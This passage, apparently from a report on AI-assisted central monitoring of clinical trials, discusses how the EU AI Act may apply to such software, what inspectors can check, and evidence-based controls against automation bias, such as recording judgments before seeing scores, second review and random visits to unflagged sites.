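Most monitoring software is probably not high-risk under the Act. Software can fall into that category in two main ways. One is by having a use listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, law enforcement or credit. Clinical trial monitoring isn't on the list. Software that scored individual site monitors for promotion or dismissal might fall under employment, but software that compares hospitals' data normally would not.

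The other route covers AI that is, or is part of, certain regulated products, including medical devices. A tool that compares sites does not diagnose or treat anyone, but one that analyzes a single participant's liver tests and recommends stopping the drug is much closer to a medical device. A platform that does both may need a separate assessment of each function.

Two other arguments could place monitoring software outside the Act. First, some of it arguably isn't AI as the Act defines it. A trigger that adds a point when more than 1% of data fields are missing only follows a rule that a person wrote. A language model that drafts a site summary is clearly AI, but the statistical models behind a data inconsistency score are harder to classify. Second, the Act exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A sponsor might claim this exemption for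 a drug trial, but the claim is weaker for a commercial product that its vendor also sells for other purposes.

The European Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The guidelines may settle some of these borderline cases.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, mainly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The obligations for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The amendment also narrows the high-risk category slightly. AI functions that only assist users or improve performance do not automatically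 make a product high-risk if their failure would not endanger health or safety.

The duty of AI literacy, meaning that staff should know enough about AI to use it sensibly, applies to AI systems of every risk level, including any monitoring software that counts as AI. Lawyers describe the amended duty differently. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), companies that provide or use AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Cooley says the duty has shifted towards the Commission and member states supporting companies, leaving each company with less to prove, but agrees that the substance of the obligation remains. On either account, a sponsor would be wise to explain automation bias to its central monitors, but would not have to show that they had stopped over-relying on the software.

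### What an inspector can check

Inspectors mostly work from records, which show some parts of a review much better than others.

| What the inspector examines | What it can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and monitoring plan | Who should review which output, and why the sponsor chose the tool | Whether staff work that way |
| Validation and configuration records | Whether the software calculates scores correctly, and who changed a threshold | Whether high scores go with serious problems |
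| Signal log and monitoring reports | Who closed a signal, when, and for what stated reason | Whether that person looked at the evidence |
| Medical records at a site | Whether the site left out adverse events | Whether a central monitor could have noticed from the trial data |

Where they apply, binding US rules on electronic records require an electronic signature to include the signer's name, the date and time, and the signature's meaning, such as review or approval. They also require systems to keep a time-stamped audit trail. An inspector can therefore tell whether a signature records a review or an approval, but still has to trust that the signer did the review.

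An inspector can learn more by starting with a problem and working backwards. Suppose an inspector visits the careless nurse's clinic and finds that 14 patients' records mention side effects that never reached the trial database. The inspector can then ask the sponsor what the dashboard showed for that clinic in March, who looked at it and what they did. Many scores change whenever new data arrive, so the sponsor can answer only if it kept the old output as well as the current score.

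The inspector can also choose a green site at random and ask how the sponsor determined that it reports adverse events appropriately. Under the guideline, "It was green" would be a weak answer, while a good one might mention a recent visit or a comparison with the site's medical records. The inspector can also pick a closed signal and ask the central monitor to explain it. Someone who investigated the site will usually remember something that isn't in the log, though after two years even a careful reviewer may not.

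If the problem at the clinic is significant, the sponsor should analyze the root cause and take corrective action. If the software marked the clinic green, the procedure required monitors to start with red sites, and nobody had time for the rest, "the central monitor missed it" would be a poor root cause, because retraining the monitor would not change any of those conditions.

Regulators do not appear to have published any inspection finding that criticises a sponsor for relying too heavily on a site ranking, or any guidance in 2026 on AI that ranks trial sites. The EMA's guideline on computerised systems in clinical trials, in effect since September 2023, covers AI in more general terms. Without a public example, sponsors have to guess how strictly an inspector would judge such reliance. Many will probably concentrate on keeping complete records, since incomplete records are the easiest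 fault to find.

Sponsors might also avoid measuring over-reliance because they fear that an inspector will use the results against them. The guideline offers some protection. According to EMA, regulators should not routinely ask for a sponsor's own audit reports, so that the audits stay independent and useful, but they may ask if they suspect serious breaches or during legal proceedings. A sponsor could therefore have its auditors test how often central monitors catch wrong suggestions without expecting every inspector to read the results. The protection may not extend to the same test run by the monitoring team, because it covers audits, which are separate from routine monitoring.

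## Which controls keep human review active, and what is the evidence for them?

No experiment appears to have tested any of these controls on central monitors. In other fields, making people decide before they see automated advice reduced over-reliance in some experiments but not in others. Explanations can make people follow advice more often without helping them notice when it is wrong. The case for visiting randomly chosen unflagged sites is stronger, because these visits can reveal what the software missed even if the central monitor has stopped looking. Published accounts mostly describe sponsors using meetings, reports and risk bands, and most of the other controls are only proposals.

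### Deciding before seeing the score

In one control, the central monitor reads a site's data and its latest visit report and records a judgment, such as "may be missing side effects, call the site", before opening the score. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a step that interrupts a quick judgment and makes the person think. Doctors already used checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose.

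In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

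When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its suggestion right away chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% under the three forcing designs. On these meals, forcing raised the share of right answers from 8% to 27%. People with no AI got 49% right, so forcing recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. Across all meals, accuracy was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Deciding before seeing the suggestion was not clearly better than waiting for it to appear.

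When the AI was wrong, people tended to do better with the designs they liked and trusted less. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who thinks professionals in high-stakes work may tolerate more friction than consumers do.

Later results are mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists cognitive forcing among the methods with a positive effect. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

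The most discouraging result comes from *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 48 participants, more than a third of them final-year students and the rest doctors, classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. The AI's accuracy was 90% on the first ten recordings, then fell to 60%, 50% and 0% on the following sets of ten. Half of the participants recorded their own judgment before seeing the AI's. On the last ten recordings, this group gave the right final answer 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

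In the group that decided first, the doctors' initial judgments did not get worse as the AI failed, so they would have done better to keep them. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned a decline in the system without being asked. The study was small, and a system that gets every case wrong is an extreme test. Still, the results suggest that people may form a sound opinion and then give it up.

A sponsor could make this control more useful by using the record to choose cases for a second review. If a monitor first writes "call the site" and then closes the signal after seeing a low score, the sponsor can send that case to someone else, so the outcome doesn't depend on one monitor resisting the score's influence. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement.

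Recording a first judgment for all 100 sites in a trial would take almost 17 hours at ten minutes per site, while a random sample of ten sites would take less than two hours. The control becomes a formality if the monitor has already seen the colours on another screen or writes "no concerns" for every site. No published account appears to describe a sponsor using this control in central monitoring.

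### Second reviewers, written reasons and meetings

An independent second reviewer assesses the same site without knowing what the first decided. If each reviewer catches 60% of the software's errors and they miss errors independently, together they catch 84%, but the second adds nothing if both miss the same errors. Reviewers who look at the same dashboard are likely to miss some of the same errors, so the second should start from other evidence, such as patient records and visit reports.

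A second opinion can also mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a contrary opinion made people rely less on an AI whether or not it was right. Second review roughly doubles staff time, so it makes most sense for signals about participants' safety. It becomes a formality when the second reviewer sees the first one's decision and signs below it. Sponsors don't appear to have published accounts of using independent second review for risk signals.

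Requiring reviewers to give written reasons is a less demanding control. They should have to give a reason for closing a signal as well as for acting on one. Otherwise, the extra paperwork for acting would encourage them to close signals. Similarly, in Beck and colleagues' experiment, people accepted more wrong figures when rejecting one took extra work.

Beauregard, Labrie and Tantsyura (2018), in *The Basics of Clinical Trial Centralized Monitoring*, recommend that regular reports give the values outside their limits, how they have changed, why they are unusual and what the team did. This is advice from practitioners, and reports that follow it would not cover a clinic just inside the limits. A sponsor could add a few sites within the limits to each report and ask for reasons for those too.

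Asking reviewers a specific question might produce better reasons than giving them an empty text box, but the evidence is weak. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. One group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another answered questions about what would happen if a step changed, a third answered both sets, and a fourth answered none.

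The assumptions group accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but the difference was clear only in comparison with the "what if" group, not with people who answered no questions. Combining the two sets of questions did not help. In a model that adjusted for the task and participants' traits, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group without questions. It is still sensible to ask whether a site with a high adverse event rate has sicker patients than average, but a sponsor shouldn't expect much from the prompt alone.

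At five minutes each, reasons for 40 signals take over three hours. Monitors under pressure will paste the same sentence into many of them.

Cross-functional meetings are better documented than the other controls on the reviewer's task. *Risk-proportionate clinical trial monitoring*, an account from a non-commercial trials unit, describes a trial management group that reviews a monitoring report on a set schedule and authorises follow-up. Higher-risk and fast-recruiting trials may need more frequent reviews. TEMPER's trial teams also held regular meetings. In *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked*, Galio (2026) recommends that clinical, data, quality and regulatory staff meet regularly and record the reasoning behind their decisions. Galio is an executive at Veeva, which sells software for this kind of oversight.

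No study seems to have compared teams' choices of sites with and without such meetings. The order of discussion probably matters. If site monitors describe their concerns before anyone shows the ranking, the team hears information that might go unmentioned if the ranking came first. If the chair instead reads down the list until time runs out, a 90-minute meeting of six people uses nine hours of staff time on work that one person could have done.

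### Workload and training

A central monitor who spends 20 minutes on each of 41 signals needs almost 14 hours. Limiting the workload means giving that person fewer trials or more help. If neither is possible, the monitor can at least list the unreviewed signals so the team can decide which can wait.

The main evidence for limits is the finding that people become complacent when they do several tasks at once. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*) ran workshops in which people checked an AI's marking of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline answers or on the AI's likely weaknesses. The researchers asked participants about their experiences and needs, so the results are not evidence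 that those strategies catch more errors.

Limits cost money because someone has to do the remaining work. A sponsor can also nominally meet a limit by raising the thresholds to produce fewer signals. Published accounts don't seem to describe any sponsor setting such a limit.

One control is to train monitors on past cases in which the software was wrong, including sites it had rated green where a visit found serious problems. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested this kind of training with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant. Participants who had experienced the decision aid's failures during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though some complacency remained.

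The wording of a warning may matter too. In one of three experiments in a medical setting, Vicente and Matute (*Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 2026) told participants either how often an AI was wrong or how often it was right. People followed fewer incorrect suggestions when the message emphasised the errors. A sponsor could therefore tell monitors that about one in five low-scoring sites in TEMPER had a critical finding, instead of saying that four in five had none.

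Sponsors train central monitors, but published accounts don't show that this training covers the software's own errors. Half a day of such training per monitor is affordable, but someone has to collect the cases. A general slide about automation bias and a short quiz would be easier to organise but would probably teach less.

### What the screen shows

Good displays make it easy to check a flag. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task unaided. For the clinic with two research nurses, the monitor could see the problem in a minute from a list of adverse events by patient and nurse, but not from a paragraph about the clinic's z-score.

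The display can also show how uncertain a rate is. The same clinic's rate of 0.013 adverse events per patient-day has a 95% interval from about 0.008 to 0.019, which ends just below the trial average of 0.020. A smaller clinic with four events in 310 patient-days has the same rate, but its interval from 0.004 to 0.033 includes the average, so it could easily be an ordinary site.

Showing an AI's uncertainty may not change what people do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists uncertainty displays among the methods with no effect. Buçinca and colleagues also tried a message that gave the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure, and the message worked no better than the explanation alone. An interval around a site's rate might work better because it is easier to relate to the evidence than a statement that "the AI is 70% confident", but this is a guess. The FDA's statisticians already plot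 data for individual patients when they check a ranking. Where the software has these charts, providing them takes little extra work, but they only help if people open them.

Grouping sites into bands avoids implying that the site in 14th place is worse than the one in 15th. Sponsors use such bands. Site monitors on risk-based schedules reported different visit intervals for high-, medium- and low-risk sites. *Determining the extent and frequency of on-site monitoring* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a trial where a dropout rate above 30% makes a visit necessary, a rate of 10% to 30% makes one advisable, and a lower rate makes one unnecessary.

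Xie and colleagues complain that sponsors often don't explain the reason for such limits. One industry rule of thumb treats a dropout rate "30% more" than expected as high risk, but it is unclear whether the increase is relative or absolute. If the expected rate is 20%, the limit could be 26% or 50%.

They propose choosing the boundary that produces the fewest wrong classifications. Suppose a well-run site would have had two serious protocol breaches by now and a badly run one six. If both kinds of site are equally common and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the boundary is:

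(6 − 2) ÷ (ln 6 − ln 2) ≈ 3.6

Four breaches then put a site in the high-risk band. If well-run sites are four times as common as badly run ones, the boundary rises by ln 4 ÷ ln 3, or about 1.3, to 4.9, and it takes five breaches. This assumes that a missed problem and a needless visit are equally bad. If missing a badly run site does four times as much harm as a needless visit, the two adjustments cancel and the boundary returns to 3.6. The method is useful because the team has to state these assumptions, but the result is only as reliable as the assumptions.

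Nobody seems to have tested whether monitors decide better with bands than with ranks. Bands lose information, and they don't help a team choose which sites to visit when it has ten in the top band and a budget for four visits. If the team sorts those ten by score to choose among them, it is using a ranking again.

Removing default actions makes the monitor choose a response before the software suggests one. The closest test is Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, in which participants saw the AI's suggestion only after clicking a button to ask for it. A sponsor using eClinical Solutions' software can leave the recommended action blank. This takes some extra time and makes decisions less consistent between monitors. If "retrain site staff" remains the first item on a menu, many monitors may choose it anyway.

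### Adding explanations

An explanation could help a monitor notice that the software has assessed a site incorrectly, or it could make a wrong flag more convincing. Recent experiments have found both effects.

The most favourable evidence comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 radiologists 20 cases with scans. Some received no help, and others received a language model's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The argument raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no help. The ranked list raised it by 2.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

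Radiologists also copied mistakes most often when they saw the ranked list. When its first diagnosis was wrong, they adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was sound, compared with about 30% when a wrong diagnosis came with a step-by-step argument. The list ranked diagnoses rather than hospitals, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who see several ranked options will weigh them all.

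The format may not explain all of the step-by-step version's advantage. The model's step-by-step answers were right in 80% of cases, while the first diagnosis on its ranked list was right in 65%. When the researchers kept only the cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step version had no significant advantage. The advantage remained in another analysis that adjusted for the model's mistakes.

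Mishra and colleagues' own experiment was less favourable. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined a photograph and the car's specifications. Explanations improved accuracy because people followed correct advice more often, but did not help them override wrong advice. Some participants saw separately what the AI concluded from the photograph and from the specifications. They followed its advice more when the two conclusions agreed, although the advice was right 75% of the time in either case. Visible disagreement between the conclusions did not change participants' decisions.

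Central monitors could make the same mistake when a site is green on both its key risk indicators and its data inconsistency score. Both results come from the same trial database, so they confirm each other less than they seem to, and neither accounts for side effects that nobody recorded.

Other results are modest. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, explanations helped a little, but people using the AI were still mostly less accurate than the AI alone. Novices followed the AI too often when it was wrong, and experienced tutors sometimes rejected it when it was right. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) showed 48 non-experts how biased an AI might be before they made mock parole decisions. The participants' decisions were only marginally fairer than those made with the same kind of balanced advice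 but no explanation.

Explanations also take time to read. The step-by-step arguments in the radiology study averaged 189 words, so a monitor with 40 signals would have about 7,500 words to read. Trigger reports already show which rules a site has met, a short explanation that a monitor can check. As far as published accounts show, longer explanations written by a language model have only been proposed for central monitoring. They would become a formality if monitors pasted them into the box for reasons.

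### Random visits to unflagged sites

In another control, the sponsor randomly selects a few sites that the software hasn't flagged and sends a site monitor to make the same checks as at a flagged site. All the controls so far depend on someone noticing a problem in the available data, but these visits can also find problems that the data don't show.

In TEMPER, monitors found a critical problem at 19% of low-scoring sites. If that rate holds, the chance that n random visits find at least one such problem is:

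1 − 0.81ⁿ

Five visits have a 65% chance of at least one positive result, and ten have an 88% chance. The rate behind these figures is uncertain because it comes from only 42 visits. If the true rate is 10%, the chances fall to 41% and 65%.

A few visits that find no critical problem are weak evidence that such problems are rare. After n clean visits, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n, which is the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of n clean visits. After 30 clean visits the limit is about 10%. The shortcut overstates the limit for small numbers, giving 30% after ten visits when the exact figure is 26%. Ten clean visits therefore can't rule out a rate as high as TEMPER's, but 15 can. A sponsor that makes five random visits in each of ten similar trials can pool all 50, and if all are clean, the limit is about 6%.

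A team can add random visits without a larger budget. Suppose it can afford 20 visits and uses five of them for random sites instead of flagged ones. At TEMPER's rates, five flagged sites would yield about 1.8 critical findings and five random ones about 1.0. The team would lose less than one critical finding on average and gain its only unbiased sample of the sites the software did not flag. The loss may be even smaller, because the team would drop the five lowest-scoring sites on its list.

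Random site checks fail as a control if staff replace an inconvenient site with one near an airport, or if the monitor knows that a site is unflagged and shortens the check. Someone outside the team should select the sites at random, and the visit plan should be the same for flagged and unflagged sites.

Sponsors use related checks. *CoCStom trial*, the protocol of a rectal cancer trial, plans full source data verification for at least 5% of participants and adapts further checks to each site's performance. *Preoperative treatment with mFOLFIRINOX or Gemcitabine/Nab-paclitaxel*, the protocol of a pancreatic cancer trial, plans audits at every site, with random checks of compliance, including whether the site reports serious adverse events adequately. Neither protocol describes random visits to sites that software has not flagged. TEMPER did not select its low-scoring sites at random either.

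### Planted signals and zero-weight triggers

A planted test signal is an artificial case with a known answer, mixed into the monitor's ordinary work. Airports use similar software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then shows screeners what they missed. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found some support for this approach in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*. Short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people stay alert afterwards, when targets were rare.

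A sponsor could test for commission errors by planting a flag that has an innocent explanation, which the monitor can find in the visit report. It could test for omission errors by copying a real site's data and deleting a quarter of the adverse events, a change that may well leave the site rated green. The copy has to stay outside the live trial database, and someone has to stop the monitor from calling a hospital about it.

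Each planted case might take a statistician a day to prepare. If a sponsor plants 16 a year and its monitors catch eight, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 75%, so the results are more useful for training than for judging the monitors. Monitors may also learn to recognise the artificial cases and review everything else as before. No published account appears to describe planted signals in routine central monitoring.

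Trial teams can use a zero-weight trigger, which adds nothing to a site's score, to test the software rather than the reviewer. Two of the TEMPER trials used one for high recruitment, but only for information. Testing new rules against visit findings was still only planned when Diaz-Montana and colleagues wrote their paper.

One candidate for a new rule is the share of the trial's work that the research nurse handles, because TEMPER's monitors found fewer serious problems where nurses did more of it. A sponsor needs about 80 visits to sites that meet the rule and 80 to sites that don't to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between critical finding rates of 40% and 20%, respectively. A single trial will rarely have that many visits, so the sponsor has to combine trials. It should also keep the new rule off the report until the visits are over, because a team that sees the rule may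 use it to choose which sites to visit.

Diaz-Montana and colleagues report that automatic triggers took substantial programming and staff time. The most likely failure is that the system keeps recording a dozen untested rules that nobody ever compares with the findings.

### Reviewing thresholds against findings

Some thresholds change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Beauregard and colleagues note that limits may change as data accumulate, and that a high query rate matters more near the end of a study, when it can delay the final data. Diaz-Montana and colleagues describe an organisation that set the weights of its risk factors by surveying its members. The survey gathered their opinions without testing them.

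A stronger review compares the thresholds with what monitors found on site visits. Suppose that in a year monitors find critical problems at nine of 24 flagged sites (38%) and four of 12 randomly chosen unflagged ones (33%). Twelve visits are too few to show that the thresholds are useless, but the team should look at what the four missed sites had in common. If three had z-scores between −1 and −2 for adverse events, a stricter limit might have flagged them. A stricter limit would also flag more sites without critical problems, so the team has to decide whether it can review the extra sites.

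The analysis takes perhaps a day, but it depends on the random visits, because data from flagged sites alone can't show what the thresholds miss. The team can write down beforehand which results would make it change a threshold, so that the annual review doesn't become a routine approval of the existing ones.

### A monitoring cycle for one trial

In a hypothetical trial of a new heart drug at 60 sites, the main worry is unreported side effects, and the sponsor can afford ten site visits per quarter. The sponsor uses a few of these controls in the following order.

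| Step | Who does it | Approximate staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Report any concerns about sites before seeing the scores | 12 site monitors | 2 hours in total |
| Judge six randomly chosen sites from their data, then open their scores | Central monitor | 1–2 hours |
| Review the signals, starting with safety, and write a reason for every action or closure | Central monitor | 10 hours |
| Review closed safety signals without seeing the first decision | Medical monitor | 2 hours |
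| Hear the site monitors' concerns, then choose eight sites from the high-risk band | Team of six | 9 hours |
| Draw two unflagged sites at random for the other visits | Statistician outside the team | A few minutes |

This comes to about 25 hours a quarter, not counting the visits. The medical monitor also reviews any site that worried the central monitor more at the first judgment than at the final one. If the central monitor runs out of time, the unreviewed signals go to the meeting as a separate list.

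If TEMPER's rate applies, the year's eight random visits have an 81% chance of finding at least one critical problem. If they find none, the rate could still be as high as 31%, so the sponsor pools the results with those from similar trials before relaxing any controls. At the end of the year, the team compares its thresholds with the findings. Planted signals and zero-weight triggers are better run across all the sponsor's trials, because one trial would provide too few cases.

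A trial of a long-approved drug with well-known side effects needs lighter controls. The sponsor could drop the first judgments and the second review, hold a shorter meeting, and visit one randomly chosen unflagged site each quarter. Four visits a year would still have a 57% chance of finding at least one critical problem if such problems were as common as in TEMPER. If a visit finds one, the sponsor can restore the second review and randomly choose more unflagged sites to visit the next quarter.
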